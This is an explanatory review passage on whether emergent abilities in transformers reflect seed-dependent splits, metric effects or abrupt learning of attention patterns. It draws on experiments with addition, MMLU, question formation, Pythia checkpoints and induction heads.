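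Zhao and colleagues found both jumps and steady rises when they trained small transformers to count from one number to another. They used 250 seeds at each model size and plotted a curve across sizes for each seed number. The curve for seed 93 jumped, while the curve for seed 205 was close to a straight line. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different shapes, so each curve is a series of independent runs, and these two are the most extreme of 250.

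### Adding longer numbers than in training

The clearest splits occurred in addition. The problems had two features that make addition easier for a transformer, both described in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024). The model reads and writes the digits in reverse, so each new digit depends only on two digits of the problem and a carry from the previous step. Letters also mark which digits belong together. With the letters but without the reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

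Zhao and colleagues trained their models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 64,000 problems with 40-digit numbers, scored by exact match. They trained each model size with 200 different seeds. In one series, the models had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. In the other, they had 1 to 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, accuracy was either very high or very low, depending on the seed. The most common accuracy jumped at a particular size in both series, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted every run with accuracy above 20% as a success. With one exception, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both improved gradually with model size.

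Runs that fail on longer problems can still learn the training problems. Zhou and colleagues trained a model ten times on numbers of up to 40 digits, with different starting weights each time. All ten runs reached nearly zero training loss within 10,000 steps and perfectly solved problems of the lengths seen in training. On 100-digit numbers, the best run got more than 98% right, but accuracy varied widely among the others. Changing only the order of the training data also changed the results, although some starting weights did well under several orders.

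This helps explain how a split can last. Once a model solves nearly all its training problems, the loss does little to change its method, whether or not that method works on longer numbers. However, the failures are not always permanent. Zhou and colleagues also saw accuracy on long numbers fluctuate considerably between checkpoints of the same run.

### Minimum capacity

The one exception to the gradual rise came between two and three layers, where a sizable number of runs first succeeded. In the series that varied the number of heads, this happened at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. The counting task also had a minimum capacity. Every one-layer model, however wide, failed on sequences twice as long as those in training, despite near-perfect results on the lengths used in training.

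At the minimum capacity, the scores split abruptly into a high group and a low group instead of spreading upward gradually. Zhao and colleagues measured this change with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance from the largest model's distribution fell sharply at the minimum capacity, before success had become the most common result.

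That sharp fall suggests that a sizeable share of runs began to succeed together. If scores are either 0 or 1, the version of the distance used here is the square root of the difference between two success rates. If 90% of the largest models succeed, the distance is 0.95 for a size at which no run succeeds. It would fall only to 0.89 if 10% of runs at that size succeeded, but to 0.71 if 40% did.

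*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* says in its plain-language summary that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". This is true of the success rate once models have enough capacity, but the rate does change suddenly at the point where they first have enough, and each run still either learns the skill or fails to.

The finding nevertheless undermines the idea that a visible jump marks the smallest model capable of a task. In the addition experiments, some runs produced models that could do the task at sizes where most runs failed. If one run in ten succeeds at a given size, a researcher needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. A single failure is therefore very weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the task.

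### Why larger models might succeed more often

Larger networks may do better because they have more chances to start with useful random weights. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports about 200,000 training runs on sparse parity tasks with a limited number of examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, which the paper attributes to luck in the starting weights. A few hidden units happen to start in a good position to find the relevant bits, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a unit.

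A simple lottery shows how gradual this effect can be. If each of n units has an independent chance r of starting well, and one such unit is enough, then

success rate = 1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 5%, networks with 2, 10, 18 and 45 units succeed about 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, the same rates as in the earlier illustration. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes roughly 22 times as many units for any small r. A graph with one run per size could still show a jump anywhere in that range.

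The lottery can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that extra units never lower the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models on the counting task, the success rate fell over part of the range before rising again. The average accuracy of the successful runs, defined here as those above 50%, kept improving throughout. Mean accuracy over all runs fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

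### Resetting part of a language model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and of the output head, which turns internal signals into token probabilities. Then they trained the whole model further on a mixture of English news articles and practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this with 80 seeds for the 500-million-parameter version, on mixtures with 5%, 10%, and 20% or more MMLU data.

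Zhao and colleagues mixed news articles with practice exam questions so that general prediction and exam answering would compete for the model's limited capacity. With 10% MMLU data, the runs split into separate groups on the MMLU test. Runs of a larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, also formed groups, but the team could run only 20 seeds per mixture. At that number, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 seeds used in the addition experiments. The larger model's results are therefore some evidence of a split, but not a precise measurement of how the success rate changes.

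The reset makes the experiment different from pretraining. All the layers below the last one begin with what they learned from Qwen's original training text, so the model probably still has much of the knowledge that MMLU tests. It has lost what the parts closest to the output had learned. The split may therefore be mainly between runs that relearn how to give their answers as letters and runs that don't. The threshold for success was also low, starting at the chance level of 25%.

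The experiment also varies the amount of relevant data more thoroughly than it varies model size. It shows that large pretrained models can split in this way, but not that the MMLU jump in an ordinary series of models comes from such a split.

### Two rules for forming a question

The third experiment trained small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions. It builds on *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A model can form a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules give a correct question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

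The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule moves the main auxiliary and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The shortcut moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fit both rules, but the test contains only sentences on which the rules differ. A model therefore scores 100% if it always uses the correct rule and 0% if it always uses the shortcut.

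The training data also includes statements that the model only has to copy. Some of these have a clause between the subject and its verb, and practice with them encourages the correct rule. Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 different seeds without any such statements, and none learned the rule, although all were perfect on questions like those in training.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models for each setting, each with a different seed. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Six-layer models were each more consistent in their answers, with most scoring 100% and a minority scoring 0%.

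A model that scores 0% here has learned a rule that works on every training question but fails on the test. Question formation is therefore a good example of how chance can determine which of two solutions a model learns, but it is a less direct analogy for a score that stays at the level of random guessing because the model lacks the skill.

Changing the data mixture also made mean accuracy jump, from near 0% to about 80%, when the share of statements favouring the correct rule reached 10%. Individual runs at that point scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. This split alone doesn't explain the sharp rise in the mean, so the share of runs that learned the correct rule must also have risen abruptly. Even when all the copied statements favoured that rule, some runs still learned the shortcut.

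Some runs also never settle. Qin and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps and found that accuracy on the decisive sentences sometimes swung up and down throughout training. The runs that stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%. For the others, the measured accuracy depends partly on when training stops.

### Splits under continuous metrics

Exact match could in principle split runs into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group even if their error rates form no groups. Suppose that the runs' error rates per digit are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%. If every digit of a 40-digit answer must be right, and errors are independent, 36% of the runs will score above 90%, 31% will score below 10%, and only a third will fall in between.

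The concern is realistic for long additions. Zhou and colleagues examined wrong answers to 100-digit problems, leaving out two runs that got almost nothing right, and found that more than 90% had a single wrong digit. A run that fails under exact match may therefore give nearly correct answers to most problems.

Zhao and colleagues checked the addition results by taking the largest loss on any token of each answer and averaging it over problems. The runs still formed two groups at the sizes where exact match had split them most clearly. In the counting task, the failing group was more spread out.

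For addition, the evidence consists of smoothed plots of the scores, without a statistical test. Supporters of the metric explanation could also object to using the largest loss, because the average loss per digit might be similar in both groups. But a model that reliably gets one digit wrong has not learned to add long numbers, and the average is a poor measure of that skill because one wrong digit barely changes it.

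For MMLU, Zhao and colleagues ran the check on negative log-likelihood, the loss on the correct answer. They used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the mixture with 10% MMLU data, the p-value was below 0.001, so results this far from a single peak would be very unlikely if the runs formed one group. The loss on question formation also had more than one peak, and the result was statistically significant.

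The continuous metric sometimes revealed more groups than accuracy did. Among the weak models trained with 5% MMLU data, accuracy was similar across runs, but the loss on the correct answers formed separate clusters. If right-or-wrong grading had created the groups, they should have appeared in accuracy and not in the loss. Pretraining loss formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak across 80 seeds, so the clusters do not simply reflect better and worse training runs.

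These results count strongly against a purely metric-based account of the splits on MMLU and question formation.

They are also easier to explain if learning is abrupt. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that starts at a strength of 0.001 grows from 10% to 90% of its full strength within a 1.9-fold increase in training time. Suppose luck makes some runs learn up to ten times faster than others, with speeds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Whenever training stops, at most 28% of the runs will be between 10% and 90%. A skill that grows without a plateau needs a 22-fold increase in training time to cover the same range, so all the runs could be within it at once.

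But abrupt learning at different times is only one possible cause of a split between seeds. In question formation, the two groups settle on different rules, and more training won't necessarily bring them together. A split at the end of training shows that the models have learned different things, but not how quickly each one learned.

### Equal loss and larger models

Lourie and colleagues claim that equal loss on the same text means equal ability, which is hard to reconcile with the splits. They also cite the work on seeds as evidence that better metrics cannot remove every irregularity in how scores change with scale. Both points can hold if the claim is limited to broad abilities that the training text tests constantly. It fails for the long additions, where runs with almost identical training loss had very different accuracy.

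Researchers had seen similar differences before the debate about emergence began. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on sentences like those in training, but from 0% to 66.2% on a test of whether the models noticed that the subject and object had changed places.

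Ordinary benchmarks usually show much smaller differences between seeds. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. If half the runs had scored 25% on a test and half had scored 60%, the standard deviation would have been about 18 points. But these models were still at chance on MMLU in the lettered format, so the experiment could not show whether runs split into low and high scorers when that score begins to rise.

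Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, likewise found stable accuracy across 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. The only two outliers were runs whose training loss had briefly spiked. Runs with similar accuracy can still differ on particular questions. On two science tests, the answers from different seeds agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

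A narrower test of the same models did reveal a split among seeds without resetting any layers. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that some seeds of the smaller Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. For simple skills, then, luck may matter only in models far smaller than current ones.

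*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger Pythia models trained with different seeds become more alike late in training, whereas the smallest ones do not. The comparison covered predictions on ordinary text, and predictions for rare words still varied more between seeds than those for common words. Whether a much larger model learns a skill that few training passages require could therefore still depend on the seed. Testing this would mean repeating expensive pretraining runs at sizes where the skill is just beginning to appear.

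## Attention patterns in small transformers and in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues found that only some seeds of the smaller Pythia models learn to continue a repeated sequence. They traced this skill to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each part of a model uses. When they copied a few finished patterns into a checkpoint that still failed, most of the ability appeared at once. This experiment changes one part of the network and keeps the scoring rule the same, so it tests the cause of a jump more directly than a learning curve can.

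### What an attention head computes

A transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, and attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. For the token at position i, a head gives itself and every earlier token j a score s_ij. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i1) + e^(s_i2) + … + e^(s_ii))

These weights are the attention pattern. The head takes some information v_j from each token and passes on the weighted average, a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i. Later parts of the network turn this average into a prediction.

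At the start of training, attention scores are nearly equal, so each token in a 512-token text gets a weight of about 0.2%. If the answer depends on a single token, the other 511 obscure its information. Giving that token more weight helps only if later parts of the model can already use the information, but those parts get little training signal from the token until its weight has grown. Both the attention weights and the later parts therefore improve slowly at first.

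### A plateau on moving-window sums

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this problem in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The network read 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and had to output 16 more. The first output copied the first input, and each later output was the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). Every training step used 256 new examples, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them.

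The network soon learned to copy the first number, but the overall loss stayed almost flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. During the plateau, the network mostly repeated itself. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the output that followed.

Attention improved more gradually. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which grew from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8 over training. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling.

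This progress hardly affected the loss, partly because a network that reads only one of the two numbers can rule out just one of the 17 possible sums. By my calculation from the task's definition, this lowers the best possible loss on that output from 2.83 to 2.77 nats. Nearly all of the possible reduction in loss comes from reading both numbers and adding them correctly.

To find out whether attention was holding the network back, Gopalani and Hu changed parts of it during training:

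| Change | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 from the start | Longer |
| Supply the finished attention pattern and train the later layers from scratch | No significant plateau |
| Supply the finished feedforward layer, which processes each token separately | Plateau remains |
| Supply the finished embeddings and output layer, which convert tokens to and from numbers | Plateau remains |

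Supplying the attention pattern also meant supplying the embeddings, but the last row shows that the embeddings alone did not help. The network spent most of the time learning to find the right numbers, and once it attended to them, it could quickly learn to add them.

The team saw similar plateaus on other tasks, including adding numbers of up to four digits. On the addition task, the network first learned the final carry, which is always 0 or 1, and only later the remaining digits. So at least a tiny network trained only on addition can learn it abruptly, as measured by loss.

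One of the tasks also showed a plateau that came from the metric. When every output had to repeat the first input, accuracy stayed flat for a short time even though the loss fell without a noticeable plateau.

### Feedback between attention and later weights

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why attention improves so slowly, a question Gopalani and Hu leave open. It uses a simpler task, in which the network reads T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last token. The network has to learn both which token to read and what the function is.

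Two quantities describe its progress. The first, w, measures how strongly the later weights express the rule, and it has to grow from 0 to √d. The second, Δ, is the lead of the correct token's attention score over the scores of the others. That token's share of attention is

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ))

which is 1/T at the start, when Δ is 0. While α is small, the equations for gradient flow are approximately

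dw/dt = α/√d

dΔ/dt = αw/√d

At first w is 0, so attention doesn't improve. The later weights improve, but very slowly, because α is only 1/T. As w grows, Δ starts to grow too, which raises α and speeds up the growth of both. The same kind of feedback produces the two-parameter sigmoid in sparse parity.

The approximate equations have a simple solution, which the paper does not give. Dividing the second by the first shows that Δ = w²/2, and the plateau then lasts about 1.25 × T√d units of time. For 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, training would look like this:

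| Share of the plateau that has passed | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, as a share of its final value | 0% | 8% | 21% | 32% |
| Attention to the correct token | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 5.1% |
| Remaining loss | 100% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 96.7% |

By the 90% mark, attention to the correct token has almost quadrupled, but the loss has fallen by only 0.3%. The loss is squared error, which has no threshold, so the plateau comes entirely from learning dynamics.

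In simulations of the full equations, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to T√d. A standard transformer with two layers and four heads per layer also improved suddenly, but its plateau grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29. The optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all affected these exponents, so the theory predicts the general behaviour better than the exponents.

The theory also predicts that repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the text, it starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau should be B times shorter. Zucchet and colleagues tested a related prediction on a recall task, in which the network reads a list of paired tokens and then must give the partner of one of them. When the relevant token was repeated in the text, networks learned the skill up to four times sooner, even though the test contained no repetition.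 But with too much repetition, they learned shortcuts that failed on the test.

The recall task requires useful attention patterns in two layers, and both patterns formed together in a single jump. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a similar transition in networks that learn which token tends to follow which in a given text. The paper also attributes successful learning to the interaction between layers and suggests that simpler solutions delay the final one.

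### Pythia before and after a jump

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same process in language models trained on ordinary text. They used the same 50 Pythia runs as van der Wal and colleagues, which cover models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and extra checkpoints during the first 512 steps.

They tested four skills, each with a single prompt:

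- **Copying:** finish the second copy of a string of digits.
- **In-context repetition:** complete a word that appeared earlier in the text, such as "attention" after "atten".
- **Pattern completion:** continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** in a sentence where John gives something to Mary, predict "Mary" and not "John".

A model counted as having a skill if the correct token was its most probable next token. For every run that had the skill by the end of training, the researchers searched for the first checkpoint that showed it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but runs of the same size acquired it at very different steps. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints.

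They then tested whether attention could explain the difference between those two checkpoints. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and saved each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the saved version. Everything else came from the earlier checkpoint, including the information that the head took from each token. They ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the top-ranked heads at once.

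These replacements recovered most of the ability the model gained between the two checkpoints. Replacing more heads raised the probability further. In the copying task, one important head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention roughly evenly in the earlier checkpoint. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had put much of its attention on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

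The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready before the model showed the skill. The earlier checkpoint could use the information when the researchers supplied the right attention patterns, but its own heads attended to the wrong positions.

### One loss drop for each learned row

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so the team also designed tasks where they did know it. In the linear-map task, a transformer reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits. A 16-by-16 table of zeros and ones specifies which three, with one row for each output bit.

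The total loss of a one-layer transformer fell in a series of sudden drops separated by plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues measured the loss on each output separately and found that each drop came from learning one row of the table. During a drop between steps 2,500 and 3,000, for example, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the three bits in one row. The order and timing in which the rows were learned varied between seeds.

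Rows that used one bit or all 16 were easy, and rows that used about half the bits were hardest. The number of possible patterns follows the same trend. There are 16 ways to choose one bit, 560 to choose three, 12,870 to choose eight and one to choose all 16.

The plateaus disappeared when the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits. With eight bits per row, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

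They found the same effect in a task where each output depended on a small group of neighbouring cells in an earlier row. As the rows got longer, the plateau did too, although the rule for reading the cells stayed just as simple. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

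### Earlier cases where the loss itself dropped

Researchers had linked attention to sudden learning before the argument over metrics began. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much transformers benefit from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed nearly constant.

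Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, formed in the same period. The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the average training loss. Some predictions got worse because the new heads copied where copying gave the wrong token. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became less likely to predict "Potter" after "Mrs" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

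Matching times alone do not show that the heads caused the improvement, and Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still called the timing an "interesting coincidence" in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. But Olsson and colleagues had also tested this by changing the architecture. An induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to read the previous token. The team removed this requirement by letting each attention score depend directly on the previous token as well. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they had otherwise lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models, disabling the finished induction heads also removed much of the benefit of earlier text. The evidence for larger models was mostly correlational, and some of them had only about 15 checkpoints.

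In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar sequence in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. The loss fell steeply over a period of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in this period, some heads began to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a noun to its adjective. Accuracy on a grammar test rose soon afterwards.

To test whether the grammar skill depended on these patterns, the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between related words. The results after 100,000 steps are below. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

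| Attention between related words | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

The lasting penalty prevented the usual jump in grammar accuracy, but the model still learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding the patterns did not improve the final accuracy and made the loss much worse, probably because these patterns competed with other useful ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected something closely related to the patterns.

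### Probability, log-probability and logits

Baherwani and colleagues present their Pythia results as evidence against the metric explanation, because probability is a continuous metric. But probability can jump even when a model improves steadily.

A transformer's final layer gives every token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If only two tokens are plausible, the probability of the correct one depends on the gap between their logits:

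probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

| Logit gap | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The gap grows by equal steps, but probability rises by 10 points in the first step and by 38 in the second. Log-probability rises fastest at the start and then levels off, so it shows no jump after a plateau. If the log-probability of the correct token does stay flat and then jump, the S-shaped formula for probability cannot explain the jump.

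Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a similar warning about experiments that replace parts of a network's activity. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust differences between logits most, because the parts of a transformer mostly contribute to its logits by addition.

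Log-probability can miss improvement in a model that is already nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that when a probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the log-probability changes by only 0.01 nats, although the logits change a great deal. A logit gap can also mislead, because it grows even when a change to the network only damages the network's preference for the wrong answer.

The Pythia study measured the probability of the correct token, so log-probability would be a useful further check. The timing of the jumps already provides some evidence. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an untrained model gives each one a probability of about 0.002%. That corresponds to a logit gap of about −10.8 if we treat all the wrong tokens as one competitor. Suppose the gap then closes at a constant rate:

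| Step at which the probability reaches 50% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the gap per 1,000 steps | 3.6 | 0.22 |
| Largest possible rise in probability between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart | 72 points | 5 points |
| Steps needed to go from 10% to 90% | 1,200 | 20,300 |

Steady improvement could therefore produce a large jump early in training, but not a late one. If the probability rises by tens of percentage points between two neighbouring checkpoints around step 50,000, the logit gap must have grown much faster than before, and log-probability would jump as well. This makes the late jumps better evidence of abrupt learning than the early ones.

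Other sudden changes have already been shown in log-probabilities. Next-token loss, which is measured in log-probabilities, dropped suddenly on moving-window sums and on single rows of the linear map. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found and the steep fall in BERT's loss also appeared in log-probabilities. For BERT's grammar scores, Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the correct sentence's share of the pair's total probability. The jump remained, but this share is the same S-shaped function of the gap in log-probability, so the jump is weaker evidence than the drop in loss.

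### Checkpoint spacing and single prompts

Pythia's regular checkpoints are about 2 billion training tokens apart. A skill that appears between two of them could have taken ten steps to develop or nearly a thousand. Either would look very steep on a graph of the whole run, and only closer checkpoints could show the shape of the rise. The problem is greatest early in training. The period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would contain only one or two of Pythia's regular checkpoints.

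Using single prompts makes the jumps easier to see. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different copying prompts at different steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at others. Single prompts also make the results more sensitive to chance, although the researchers report that models did not lose a skill once they had gained it.

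If different prompts depend on a shared skill, they should also depend on some of the same heads. In seven runs of the largest model, pairs of prompts that test copying shared an average of 23% of their important heads, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. The figure ranged from 7% to 46% across the runs. This suggests that the prompts share only part of a mechanism.

### Why the interventions are stronger evidence

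On linear maps with eight bits per row, one network learned the task within 1,000 steps, while another had learned almost nothing after 10,000. The runs differed only in the bonus for attention to the correct bits, so slow learning of the attention pattern must have caused the delay. The choice of axes and metric affects how steep a learning curve looks, but it cannot explain this difference because it was the same for both runs.

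With moving-window sums, supplying the finished attention pattern removed the plateau, but supplying other finished parts did not. The metric explanation does not account for this difference. A shorter plateau would not be enough evidence by itself, because any change that helps a network learn could make a jump come sooner.

The Pythia experiment is further from ordinary training because the researchers changed the models only while testing them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activity from a successful run into a failing one can show that the activity is sufficient for a result, but not that it is necessary. Copying the old patterns into the later checkpoint would test whether the model needed the new ones. Chen and colleagues add that a part the finished model needs may not have been necessary for learning the skill. Interventions during training, such as their penalty, test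 this directly.

The way the researchers chose the heads may also exaggerate the effect. They picked the heads that most increased the probability of the correct token on a prompt, then measured their combined effect on the same prompt. Choosing heads on one prompt and testing them on another would be stricter.

Measuring the effect by probability can also make the heads seem to depend on one another more than they do. Suppose each of 16 heads adds 0.5 to the logit gap, starting from −4. The first four raise the probability from 2% to 12%, and the next four raise it to 50%, although both groups add 2 to the logit gap. The choice of metric also affected the results of a factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the relative importance of one position in the prompt was 4.33 when measured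 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

Despite these weaknesses, the replacements show, as the learning curves could not, that the earlier checkpoint lacked a large part of the ability because of where its heads attended. The attention patterns that supplied this part formed within the next 1,000 steps.

### From training time to model size

Most of these experiments track a skill during training, while GPT-3's addition scores jumped as model size increased. Slow learning of attention patterns could still explain such a jump if larger models learn the patterns sooner, and the larger Pythia models did learn the four skills sooner on average.

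More attention heads may be one reason. On linear maps, adding heads lowered the final loss, and a network with 128 very small heads learned quickly even though its total width was no greater. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each extra head gives the network another chance to find the right pattern. Adding layers did not help on this task, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps.

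It is unclear how far this explanation extends. The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the four skills were much simpler than answering exam questions or solving math problems. Zucchet and colleagues note that other parts of a network can also learn abruptly, and that jumps that appear as total training compute grows could come from longer training, greater capacity or both. Researchers could test whether the same cause operates in a much larger model by copying attention patterns between checkpoints from just before and just after its arithmetic improves.
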